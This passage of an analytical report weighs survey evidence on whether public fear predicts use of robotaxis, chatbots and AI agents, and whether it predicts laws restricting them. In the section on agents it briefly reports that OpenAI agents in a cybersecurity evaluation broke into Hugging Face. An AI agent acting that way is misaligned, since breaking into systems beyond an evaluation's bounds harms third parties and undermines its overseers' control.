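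| Lane keeping | Partly, since owners can switch it off | Yes, once they had the car | Steering unaided | 50% of non-owners trusted it | On in 51% of equipped cars, later nearly 90% |
| Tesla's supervised self-driving | Yes | Yes, in free trials | Driving oneself | No matching survey | About 12% of Teslas |
| Contact-tracing apps | Yes, except in Singapore | Yes, they were free | Doing nothing | About 75% willing | 3% to 28% of the population |
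| Robotaxis | Yes | Yes, for one fare | Uber, Lyft or one's own car | 71% uncomfortable | 5% to 7% of adults have ridden |

Use tracked who chose the system more closely than it tracked users' attitudes. When a landlord or a transit authority chose, nearly everyone rode, including people who felt uneasy. Most people didn't use a system they had to opt into, even when three quarters of them had been in favor. Use of lane keeping, which was on unless drivers turned it off, fell in between.

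People could try the system cheaply in every case, so cheap trials can't explain the differences, though they may still help. A Polish study described in Łukasiewicz – ITECH's *What Influences Public Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles?* found that fear of technology did not directly lead people to reject autonomous vehicles. Anxious people paid more attention to whether the vehicles would be useful and easy to use, and to whether they could test them first. But the study measured acceptance rather than use, and Tesla's free month suggests that a smooth trial can still win few customers.

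Robotaxis belong with the apps and the Tesla package, because passengers choose them ride by ride and usually have another way to travel. The elevator is a popular analogy but therefore a poor guide to robotaxi adoption. It would be a better guide if robotaxis became so cheap that human-driven taxis disappeared, because uneasy passengers without cars would then have about as little choice as people who work on high floors have about taking the elevator.

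Six cases are far too few to establish any of this firmly, especially since the systems differ in many other ways. For example, a metro is much more useful to most people than a contact-tracing app was.

### The failures nobody remembers

The choice of cases is also a problem. People who want to reassure others about a new machine mention the elevator because everyone now uses elevators. Most machines that the public disliked and then avoided have vanished, and few people remember them well enough to cite them.

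Remembering successes more often than failures can distort the record a great deal. Suppose that people fear 100 new technologies, of which 20 succeed and 80 fail. If writers remember 18 of the successes and only 4 of the failures, then 82% of the remembered cases (18 of 22) are technologies that succeeded despite fear, although the true rate is 20%. Companies add to the bias when they drop a product because market research shows that people are afraid of it, since nobody finds out whether customers would have stayed away.

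It is hard to find a sound example of the opposite outcome, in which people say they are uncomfortable with a machine and then refuse to use it. Fewer than one in five people outside China said they would be comfortable with pilotless passenger aircraft, but no airline sells tickets for such a flight, so nobody has had the chance to refuse.

Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine, sedated patients during procedures such as colonoscopies without an anesthesiologist. American anesthesiologists objected to it, few hospitals bought it, and the company stopped selling it in 2016. But the anesthesiologists had their own work to protect, hospitals may have had financial reasons not to buy, and there seems to have been no survey of patients or hospital buyers that could count as a forecast. The case shows that an automated machine can fail amid opposition, but not that stated fear predicted the failure.

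One way to avoid the bias is to take an old survey and follow up everything it asked about. The Kennedys survey allows this on a small scale, because it covered eight kinds of automated transport before anyone knew which would succeed. In the United States, nearly equal shares of respondents were comfortable with driverless taxis (25%) and truck platooning (26%), in which automated trucks follow each other closely to save fuel. Robotaxi ridership has since grown quickly, but truck platooning has barely been adopted. Daimler gave up on it in 2019 because the savings were too small, and Peloton Technology, a leading American platooning startup, closed in 2021.

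## Does worry about AI predict who uses chatbots and AI agents?

Worry about what AI will do to society only weakly predicts who uses chatbots. Distrust of what chatbots tell people predicts use better, although some of that distrust may come from not having used them. Chatbots are a useful comparison with robotaxis because anyone with a phone can try one for free. Supply hardly limits their use, so any effect of attitudes is easier to see.

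### Concern and use since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked members of the same panel about both their concern over AI and their use of chatbots. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the share who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the share who use ChatGPT.

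| Year | More concerned than excited | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | |
| 2022 | 38% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, then barely moved while the share using ChatGPT more than doubled. The two questions weren't always in the same survey (in 2026, Pew asked about use in February and concern in June), but a few months can't explain such different trends. In 2026, Pew also changed its question about use from whether people had ever used ChatGPT to whether they ever use it. The new question probably misses some people who tried it once and stopped, so it shouldn't exaggerate the growth.

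Other measures of opinion have changed more, with no visible effect on use. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who believed AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. ChatGPT use grew by about eight percentage points a year while opinion was improving and by ten points in the year it got worse.

The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that in Quinnipiac's polling, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55% in about a year, while the share using it for research rose from 37% to 51%. Quinnipiac's figure for harm is much higher than Gallup's, probably because Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer.

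The pattern also appears outside the United States. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. They found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. However, people in emerging economies trusted AI more and used it more than people in rich countries. Trust may therefore help predict where use is highest, even though it doesn't predict growth in use.

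Age is a worse guide to concern than to use.

| Age | More concerned than excited, June 2026 | Use chatbots, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% |
| 30–49 | 51% | 61% |
| 50–64 | 47% | 42% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 23% |

Adults under 30 are almost as concerned as those over 65 but nearly three times as likely to use chatbots. If lower concern predicted heavier use, people aged 50 to 64 would be the heaviest users. But group averages can't show whether the worried people within each age group are the ones who avoid chatbots, and finding out requires asking the same people about both concern and use.

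### Distrust and use in the same people

The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from the research organization NORC draws on a November 2025 survey of 1,090 American adults. The survey asked how often they used AI for personal activities, whether they trusted the information AI provides, and whether they thought AI would make society better or worse over the next 20 years.

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Some or a lot of trust in its information | Expect it to make society worse |
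|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 31% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 47% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 63% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 65% |

Occasional users were almost as pessimistic about society as people who never used AI, but they were nearly three times as likely to trust its information. So distrust separates non-users from occasional users, while pessimism about society mainly separates frequent users from everyone else.

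Bayes' rule turns these figures around to give the share of people with each attitude who use AI.

| Attitude | Use AI at all | Use AI daily |
|---|---|---|
| Some or a lot of trust in its information | 85% | 33% |
| Little or no trust | 40% | 8% |
| Do not expect it to make society worse | 71% | 32% |
| Expect it to make society worse | 55% | 12% |

Trust in AI's information has a correlation of about .47 with using AI at all, compared with about .16 for views about society. On the discrimination scale, trust scores 0.74 and views about society score 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Trust therefore separates users from non-users about as well as comfort separated robotaxi riders from non-riders in the Heartbeat survey (0.76).

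Trust in AI is more useful than views about society for guessing whether an individual uses AI. AI use is common enough that guessing everyone in NORC's sample uses it would be right for 62% of them. Guessing that people use AI if they trust it, and don't otherwise, would be right for about 73%. Guessing from views about society in the same way would be right for only 57%, which is worse than ignoring the survey answers.

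Part of the link between trust and use probably comes from people gaining trust as they use AI. NORC suggests that the two reinforce each other. The correlation of .47 is well above the average of .30 that Conner and Norman report for studies that measure attitudes first and behavior later. If that average held for chatbots, a good part of the difference in trust between users and non-users would have developed after people started using them.

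Greater knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain why frequent users trust it more. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026, in which 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. Asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for the whole sample.

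### What browsing records add

All of these figures rely on self-reported AI use. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Emily McKinley and colleagues that checked up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. Among the public, AI sites made up only 0.44% of website visits. People's estimates of their AI use correlated only moderately with their browsing records.

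Members of the public with more favorable views of AI were "somewhat more likely" to use it. Dolan gives no coefficient, and in a sample of 455 a correlation as small as about .09 can be statistically significant, so the link could be quite weak. The study also did not cover phone apps or any browser except Chrome, which could have hidden a stronger link.

People's earlier habits may predict adoption better than their opinions do. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used American households' browsing records from before and after ChatGPT's release. Much of the difference in adoption between households could be predicted from the time they had already been spending on activities that ChatGPT could replace. Using ChatGPT can't have caused this earlier browsing, whereas using chatbots may have affected the trust that surveys measured. The result also fits the technology acceptance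 model's emphasis on usefulness. But the study didn't measure attitudes, so it can't show whether distrust kept some households from adopting a tool that would have suited them.

### Why people abstain

In February 2026, about half of American adults didn't use chatbots. In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), Gottfried and colleagues asked nonusers about five possible reasons.

| Reason | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
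|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust the information to be accurate | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

People who don't use chatbots often cite worries about privacy and errors, but their most common reason is that they don't want to use one. The average non-user gave nearly two major reasons, and someone with no interest in chatbots can easily agree that they are also inaccurate and bad for privacy. So it is unclear how many non-users would start if the privacy problem were solved.

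Privacy worries are common among users too. In the same survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Even if every non-user was among them, at least 20% of adults, or about two in five chatbot users, must have both used chatbots and held this view.

Pew's list of reasons for abstaining didn't include job losses, loss of human control or any other harm to society, so it can't be used to compare worries about society with worries about one's own use. NORC's survey allows a rough comparison, in which distrust of AI's information predicted abstention much better than worries about society did. But this distrust isn't purely a measure of fear, since someone may avoid a chatbot that gives wrong answers simply because it is less useful.

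Some people's reasons for not using chatbots have little to do with their attitudes. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that 151 of 373 non-users in Italy (40.5%) either hadn't heard of AI chatbots or couldn't use them. The other 59.5% preferred not to use them or saw no need to. Both groups wanted guarantees about privacy and reliability, but most of the first group also wanted help learning to use a chatbot.

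Pew also asked non-users how likely they were to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. Only 21% thought it at least somewhat likely, 67% thought it unlikely, and 12% weren't sure. By Sheeran's estimates, 53% of people who intend to act typically do so, as do 7% of the others. At those rates, about 17% of non-users would start within the year. If nobody stops, the share of adults using chatbots would rise from 49% to about 57% by February 2027, slightly slower than the recent pace of 16 points in the 18 months before the survey. About a third of the new users would be people who hadn't said they were likely to start.

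### When worry about society does predict use

The best case for treating worries about society as a predictor of AI use comes from Britain. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) analyzed government surveys of 9,172 people from 2023 and 2024. They combined worries about AI's effects on mental health, the climate, data privacy and jobs into one index. They tested how well this index, along with education, occupation and self-rated knowledge of AI, predicted who used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week.

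Worry was one of the two most important predictors of use for women in every age group and for men over 35. It ranked fifth for young men. This difference could explain part of the gender gap in use, with rates of 20.9% for men and 15.5% for women.

Worry contributed between 9% and 20% of the models' predictive power, but the models didn't predict very well, scoring between 0.61 and 0.70 on the discrimination scale with all the predictors included. The worry index also includes privacy, which is at least partly a worry about one's own use, so the result doesn't isolate concern for society.

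Stephany and Duszynski also compared similar people across the two years. Among women aged 18 to 35, use rose from 14% to 34% alongside greater optimism about AI's effect on society. Among men of the same age, it rose from 22% to 38%. Only the women's increase was statistically significant, but increases of 20 and 16 points are too close to show that optimism matters more to women. The people compared were different each year, so the study did not observe anyone changing their mind.

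The British data are from a period when only about 17% of people used generative AI weekly. NORC's later American survey suggests that frequent users are still less worried about AI's effect on society. People who didn't expect AI to make society worse were more than twice as likely to use it every day as people who did. These worries might therefore help forecast how much people will use AI, even if they are little help in predicting who will try it.

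### Why use can rise despite distrust

Using a chatbot benefits the user, while most of the harms that people fear would affect everyone. Someone worried about mass unemployment who stops using chatbots would lose the convenience and face almost the same risk. In Pew's February 2026 survey, people were more negative about AI's effect on society (40% expected harm and 16% benefit) than on themselves (31% and 23%). About 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said they hurt it. In NORC's survey, nearly half of AI users expected AI to make society worse, which is hard to explain if people decide whether to use it based mainly on whether they think it is good for the world.

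Chatbots are also easy to try. ChatGPT has had a free version since it came out, and a user who dislikes an answer can close the window. If this draws in skeptical people, occasional users should have opinions similar to those of non-users. The two groups do have similar views about society, but they differ in how much they trust AI's information. The comparison doesn't show that the low price caused the similarity. A better test would be to see who stopped using a chatbot when it started charging.

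Some people use AI because their employer expects it. In 2025, the chief executive of Shopify, an online-shopping company, told employees that using AI was now a basic expectation. In Pew's survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, but the survey didn't show how many had a choice. If employers' demands were the main reason for growth, AI use should have grown faster at work than at home. But in NORC's surveys, the share of people who never used AI fell by 13 points in both settings between April and November 2025, from 58% to 45% at work and from 51% to 38% at home. Employers' demands may still explain some of the growth at work, and people who learn to use AI there may then use it at home.

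Companies also build AI into products that people already use, so some people use it without choosing to or noticing. Google now puts AI-written summaries above many of its search results. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read such summaries, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure. Since only 49% used chatbots, at least a fifth of the people who didn't use chatbots read text written by the same kind of system. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* examined the browsing of 900 adults and found that about six in ten had visited a search page with an AI summary in March 2025. Some of them may not have read the summary, but many people who distrust AI have evidently been shown its answers without asking for them.

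This makes it hard to say how many people abstain. YouGov found that 30% of American adults hadn't used AI in the year before December 2025. NORC found that 38% didn't use it for personal purposes a month earlier, and 51% told Pew two months later that they didn't use chatbots. Some of the spread may come from differences between the samples, but "AI" is also a much broader term than "chatbot". Any forecast of how many people will stay away out of distrust depends on which of these definitions of use it adopts.

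### Agents that act on people's accounts

Distrust might matter more for personal agents than for chatbots, because a user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent can send an email or spend money before the user notices a mistake. The title of the Rutgers report sums up a common attitude, that people use AI but don't want it in charge. In Quinnipiac's poll, 80% said they would refuse a job with an AI supervisor.

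People also seem more willing to get information from AI than to let it decide. In a poll by the research center AP-NORC, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November 2026 elections, but only 10% had used or planned to use it to decide who to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Even so, many people signed up quickly for an agent. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, within a month and a half. That is about 3% of the two countries' adults. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans, and on December 2 opened them to people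 paying $20 a month. Early use of Dots will therefore depend as much on who pays for ChatGPT as on who trusts an agent.

These numbers are consistent with the polls. If 80% of people would never let an agent act for them, the remaining 20% would still be six times Muse's 10 million users. We also can't tell from an account how much its owner has delegated, since one person may let Muse pay bills while another asks it for recipes. The share of users who connect their email or a payment card, and how many of them later disconnect it, would be much better evidence.

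The poll questions are also a poor match for the decision to use an AI agent. Someone who would refuse to work for an AI might still let one book a table. A question such as "Would you let an agent spend up to $50 from your account without asking you first?" would be a better match, particularly if the pollster later checked whether the same people had let an agent do this.

OpenAI's agent incidents may help show whether bad news drives users away. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Muse gained its 10 million accounts after the break-in, so the incident didn't put those people off agents altogether. But Muse belongs to another company, and it might have grown faster without the incident.

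Opinion doesn't seem to have shifted much either. In AP-NORC's poll of September 24–28, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 63% in Pew's February survey. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly all of AP-NORC's chose an answer. The AP-NORC poll also predates OpenAI's disclosure of more incidents in October.

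Neither survey measured whether people used AI less after the break-in. The best evidence would be weekly counts of active users of OpenAI's and its rivals' products, from before July until after the October disclosures. If worried customers had switched from OpenAI to its rivals, OpenAI's count would have fallen and theirs would have risen. If customers had lost confidence in agents generally, growth should have slowed across the industry.

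## Does fear predict laws and bans better than it predicts use?

Fear is more likely to affect laws than ridership, but there is little evidence that it predicts which places will restrict robotaxis. Texas lets companies run robotaxis and New York doesn't, though people in both states are uneasy about them. Existing law, drivers' unions and who issues the permits seem to explain more of the difference than fear does.

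### Customers and citizens

Someone who has never taken a robotaxi can't reduce ridership by fearing them, but can vote, sign a petition, complain to the city council or testify at a hearing, and their vote counts as much as a frequent rider's. A robotaxi company can do well with a few percent of the public as customers, but a majority that wanted a ban could, at least in principle, shut it down.

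Many people who don't want to ride in robotaxis don't want to ban them either. City & State's *Poll* (2026) describes a January survey of 500 New York City residents by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report. Of those surveyed, 32% were interested in riding in a robotaxi, 34% thought robotaxis should be legal, and 45% thought they should be illegal. So at least 23% of respondents expressed no interest in riding but didn't call for a ban.

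If the survey is right, roughly two million adults in the city would be interested in a ride, far more than Waymo would need to fill its cars. None of them can hail one, because state law requires a human driver.

People may be willing to ride in driverless cars but dislike what the cars would do to society. Behram Wali of the University of California San Diego analyzed a Pew survey of 4,631 adults from late 2021 (HealthDay, 2026). In the survey, 85% expected ride-hailing and delivery workers to lose their jobs to driverless cars. About 46% expected the cars to widen the gap between rich and poor, and 6% expected them to narrow it. Pew had reported that 37% would want to ride in a driverless car, so at least 22% of adults expected job losses and still wanted to ride.

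Wali argues that people's willingness to ride is related to these economic fears. A single survey can't show that the fears cause the reluctance, and people who expect job losses may not want a law to prevent them. But the worries were also common among people with higher incomes and more education, who were more open to riding, so a company's customers could also criticize it at a public hearing.

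### What people want from regulation

In the national survey that Batur and Pendyala describe, three in four adults agreed that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. Riders were as likely to agree as non-riders, although they were more than three times as likely to be comfortable riding alone. Fear of riding is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people want oversight. The statement is also easy to agree with because it doesn't specify what the community would decide.

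Large majorities also favor regulation when the questions are more specific. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) covers a June survey in three Texas cities by Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States. Only 36% of respondents in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered autonomous vehicles safe. Between 80% and 83% wanted to require companies to report every collision, and 72% to 79% wanted mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions. FOX 4 concludes that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stricter standards, though it gives no figure for that support.

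Austin residents were the most likely to call the vehicles safe, but also the most likely to say that Tesla should not operate its Robotaxi service (73%, compared with 65% in Houston and 60% in Dallas). They may have been distinguishing between companies. A general question about fear would not measure that distinction, even though regulators can act on it by restricting one company and not the others.

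People often want a human in the car. Wilson (2026) reports in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* that Torontonians would let Waymo test its cars only with a human driver behind the wheel. In RABA Research's *RABA Texas Survey* (2023), 80% of respondents supported a proposal to require a human safety operator in any autonomous vehicle on Texas highways. That figure is probably too high, because RABA counted every respondent as a yes or a no, and some may have been thinking of driverless trucks.

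Groups that want stricter rules paid for some of these polls. Two such groups released surveys of Illinois voters in February 2026 (Miller, 2026, *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis*). ABATE, a motorcyclists' group promoting its own bills, surveyed 503 likely voters in Chicago and three counties. Of these, 38% viewed sharing the road with driverless taxis favorably and 50% unfavorably. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, found that almost two thirds of voters statewide opposed allowing any driverless vehicles on the road.

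ABATE then told its respondents about four proposed safety reforms and asked again. The unfavorable share rose only from 50% to 54%, but the "very unfavorable" share rose from 22% to 35%. The information seems to have strengthened existing opposition without creating many new opponents. This could matter politically, since people with strong views are more likely to act on them. But the respondents had just heard one side's case, and the effect may not have lasted.

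Advocates also use polls to press for laws. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, said leaders should treat her group's national poll as "a clear mandate to act", according to AI Online. If the groups that lobby hardest also commission the most polls, places with active opponents will tend to have both unfavorable polls and restrictive laws, even if the public there is no more afraid than elsewhere.

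### Places that allowed robotaxis and places that didn't

| Place | Robotaxis without a human driver | Local opinion | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Legal with permits | San Francisco voters: 44% support in 2023, 67% in 2025 | Two state agencies |
| Texas | Legal with state authorization | 22% to 36% in three cities call the vehicles safe | The state |
| New York | Illegal | New York City residents: 34% want them legal, 45% illegal | The state, with city permits for testing |
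| Massachusetts | Not yet legalized | No comparable poll | The state, though Boston is considering its own rules |

Law and public opinion seem to match in San Francisco and New York City, but the timing in San Francisco doesn't suggest that law followed opinion. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour, over the objections of city officials. GrowSF's polls didn't find majority support until 2025. Nationally, people are more likely to want robotaxis legal if they live where Waymo operates, according to City & State. So even a strong correlation between opinion and law could arise because legalization makes people more favorable to robotaxis.

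California's restrictions since then, on Cruise in 2023 and on Waymo's freeway driving in 2026, followed specific incidents. San Francisco has little control over whether the cars can operate there. KQED's *Waymos* (2025) reports that one of the city's supervisors wants to let counties decide, even though two thirds of the city's voters support the cars.

Texas is the clearest counterexample. Two years after RABA's poll, the legislature passed SB 2807, which requires companies to get state authorization but doesn't require a human in the car. Companies themselves certify that their vehicles can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails. The law made Texas somewhat stricter, so legislators didn't ignore safety, but it fell far short of what 80% of respondents had said they wanted.

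ABC13's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) discusses the Texas law together with two Waymo incidents in the state in March and April 2026. In Houston, a car tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane, and on another Texas road, a car drove into floodwater. But Texas enacted the law in June 2025, according to Reason Foundation's *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026), so alarm about the incidents can't explain it.

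The best evidence that public opinion affects laws on self-driving cars comes from New York. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting robotaxis operate outside New York City. In early February, a Siena poll found self-driving cars "deeply unpopular", in the words of WSHU's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026). Most New Yorkers feared job losses and said they would feel unsafe sharing the road with the cars, according to *Hochul’s self-driving push hits resistance* (2026). Hochul, who faced reelection that November, withdrew the plan within weeks.

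The timing is consistent with the poll influencing Hochul's decision, but her office pointed to organized groups and politicians. In Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026), a spokesperson said that conversations with "stakeholders, including in the legislature" had shown that the proposal lacked support. Legislators may have been thinking of the poll, the unions or both.

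National figures don't suggest that fear predicts laws well. Most Americans are uneasy about driverless cars, but about half the states permit them. If most people are uneasy in every state, predicting a ban wherever a majority is uneasy would be right only about half the time. Fear could still predict restriction if it is much stronger in the restrictive states. Nobody seems to have tested this, which would require asking the same question in many states before their legislatures acted, then accounting for unions and existing laws.

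### Unions, companies and the rules already in place

Drivers' unions have been prominent wherever governments delayed or blocked robotaxis. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a *Boston Globe* report that Governor Maura Healey's administration dropped a provision that would have legalized driverless ride services after meeting labor leaders, including those of the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers.

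A proposed Boston ordinance would ban driverless cars until the city has studied their effect on drivers' jobs, and would then require a human safety operator (Claims Journal, 2025). GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025) describes a rally by the App Drivers Union and the Teamsters on the day of a council hearing. One councilor quoted in Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* said it was "important that we listen when we hear from the Teamsters". *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that the groups that testified against the cars in neighboring Cambridge raised both economic and safety risks.

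The opposition in New York was broader. Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*, attributes it to an alliance of unions, safety advocates and the Uber-backed Independent Drivers Guild. The guild had gathered more than 20,000 signatures for a ban, equal to about 0.3% of New York City's adult population. A tiny part of the public can therefore get attention if somebody organizes it.

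Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blames the taxi lobby, the unions and Mayor Zohran Mamdani. The Independent reports that a taxi drivers' union skeptical of robotaxis helped elect Mamdani. The city's pilot of eight Waymo cars, with humans at the wheel, ended on March 31, and the mayor was "showing no eagerness to revive it" (Zipper, 2026, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*).

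Union membership alone does not explain which states allow robotaxis. About a fifth of New York's workers belong to a union, compared with about one in twenty in Texas. But California allows robotaxis even though its rate, about one in seven, is roughly the same as Massachusetts's. California's legislature passed Teamsters-backed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human in heavy driverless trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

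Companies lobby too, with mixed success. Waymo spent about $1.1 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026 and lost. An Uber-backed group spent $12.7 million over the same period and won the car insurance changes it wanted, according to Jefferson (2026) in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*. The campaigns were about different issues, so we can't conclude that Waymo would have won by spending more. Waymo has since funded a new advocacy group in the state, so it apparently expects public support to help.

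Existing law may matter more than either side's spending. New York law required a driver, so opponents only had to stop a proposal to change it. Texas already allowed driverless cars and has barred cities from regulating them since 2017, so opponents there would need a new state law.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose any change in the law needs approval from a governor and two legislative chambers, each deciding independently. In a state that bans robotaxis, each has a 70% chance of approving legalization. In a state that allows them, each has a 30% chance of approving a ban. Now suppose rising fear lowers each chance of approving legalization to 60% and raises each chance of approving a ban to 40%.

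| Current law | Proposed change | Chance of passing before | Chance of passing after | Effect of fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis banned | Legalize them | 34% (0.7³) | 22% (0.6³) | 13 points less likely |
| Robotaxis legal | Ban them | 3% (0.3³) | 6% (0.4³) | 4 points more likely |

The same change in opinion has more than three times the effect where robotaxis are already illegal. In reality the decisions aren't independent, because governors and legislators watch each other, but anyone who wants change still has to win more of them.

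In Minneapolis, a restriction failed even though a majority of the city council supported it. The council passed an ordinance requiring human monitors in driverless rideshare vehicles, although the mayor had criticized it before the vote (MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026)). He vetoed it, and FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reports that the council failed to override him.

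### When policy follows public opinion

Most political scientists who have studied public opinion and policy have found a link between them. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Page and Shapiro examined 357 cases in which American opinion had changed significantly. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of them, in the opposite direction in 22%, and not at all in 33%. When policy did change, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time.

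Burstein reviewed earlier studies in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) and found that opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the tests. The effect was stronger on issues that people care about and pay attention to. In *Why Estimates of the Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy Are Too High* (2006), he argued that the research exaggerates the link because pollsters tend to ask about prominent issues, on which politicians are most likely to listen to the public. Most proposals before Congress are never polled.

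The research on states is the most relevant to robotaxis. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared state laws with estimates of state opinion on 39 policies. States with more support for a policy were more likely to have it, but the law matched majority opinion only about half the time. Laws matched opinion more often on salient issues.

Gilens and Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on whether a change was adopted once they controlled for the preferences of wealthy people and interest groups. Even when 80% of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

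Critics object that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich won 53% of the time, only slightly more often than the middle class. This weakens the claim that the rich have more influence, but not the finding that popular changes often fail. That finding would help explain why Texas has no rule requiring a human operator.

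Salience could also explain why the unions are so effective. Robotaxis threaten drivers' income but are a minor issue for most voters. Massachusetts has about 5.7 million adults. If half of them opposed robotaxis and 1% of those opponents would change their vote over the issue, that would be about 29,000 votes. If half of the 70,000 drivers would do the same, that would be 35,000. The drivers would then swing more votes than all the other opponents combined, even though they would barely show up in a statewide poll. Mark Fagan of Harvard, quoted by Wilkins, calls unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc".

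Public unease may still help the unions. A governor can drop a robotaxi plan with less political risk if few voters will miss it, and a safety argument appeals to people who don't drive for a living. On this view, fear makes restriction politically easy, but it still takes someone with a strong reason to organize. This explanation fits New York and Massachusetts, but so does one in which public fear played no part, since the unions would have opposed the plans anyway.

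### Laws on AI

Polls on AI regulation find majorities at least as large. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In a Pew poll the same year, 58% worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried it would go too far.

Few studies test whether fear and safety beliefs affect AI laws, partly because most of the laws are new. One of the first, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024), by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, found that Democratic and more liberal state legislators were more likely to vote for AI bills that protect consumers. Among the public, Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI in 2025. If legislators' votes differ by party but public worry does not, polls on worry will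 poorly predict which states pass these bills.

Polls can be unreliable when few people have heard of a bill. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. A poll for the Center for AI Safety, which supported the bill, found 77% of Californians in favor. A poll for the state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favor. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but with results that far apart, it is hard to say whether he defied the public. In 2025 he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

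Policy matched public opinion in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a measure meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Polls had found the idea unpopular, but state officials from both parties also fought it, so the vote doesn't show how much public opinion mattered.

Data centers may provide a better test, because their neighbors live with the noise and the demand for power and water. In Texas Politics Project's *June Poll Finds a Competitive U.S. Senate race in Texas*, 56% of voters opposed building one in their community, three quarters of them strongly. Insurance Journal's *New Poll Shows Majority of Texans Oppose Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that Republican state officials were already increasing their scrutiny of the tech industry. Republican voters, however, were almost evenly divided, with 42% in favor of a local data center and 44% against.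 If Texas restricts data centers but not robotaxis, the strength of people's opposition will seem to predict laws better than the number who say they are worried.

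## How should forecasters and policymakers use these surveys?

People don't buy everything they say they will, so market researchers estimate the gap between stated intentions and purchases and correct for it. The same methods can turn a poll about robotaxis into a forecast, but the correction is hardest to estimate for new products. Forecasts about the risks of AI are even harder to make because they depend on voters, companies and regulators as well as customers.

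### Discounting what people say

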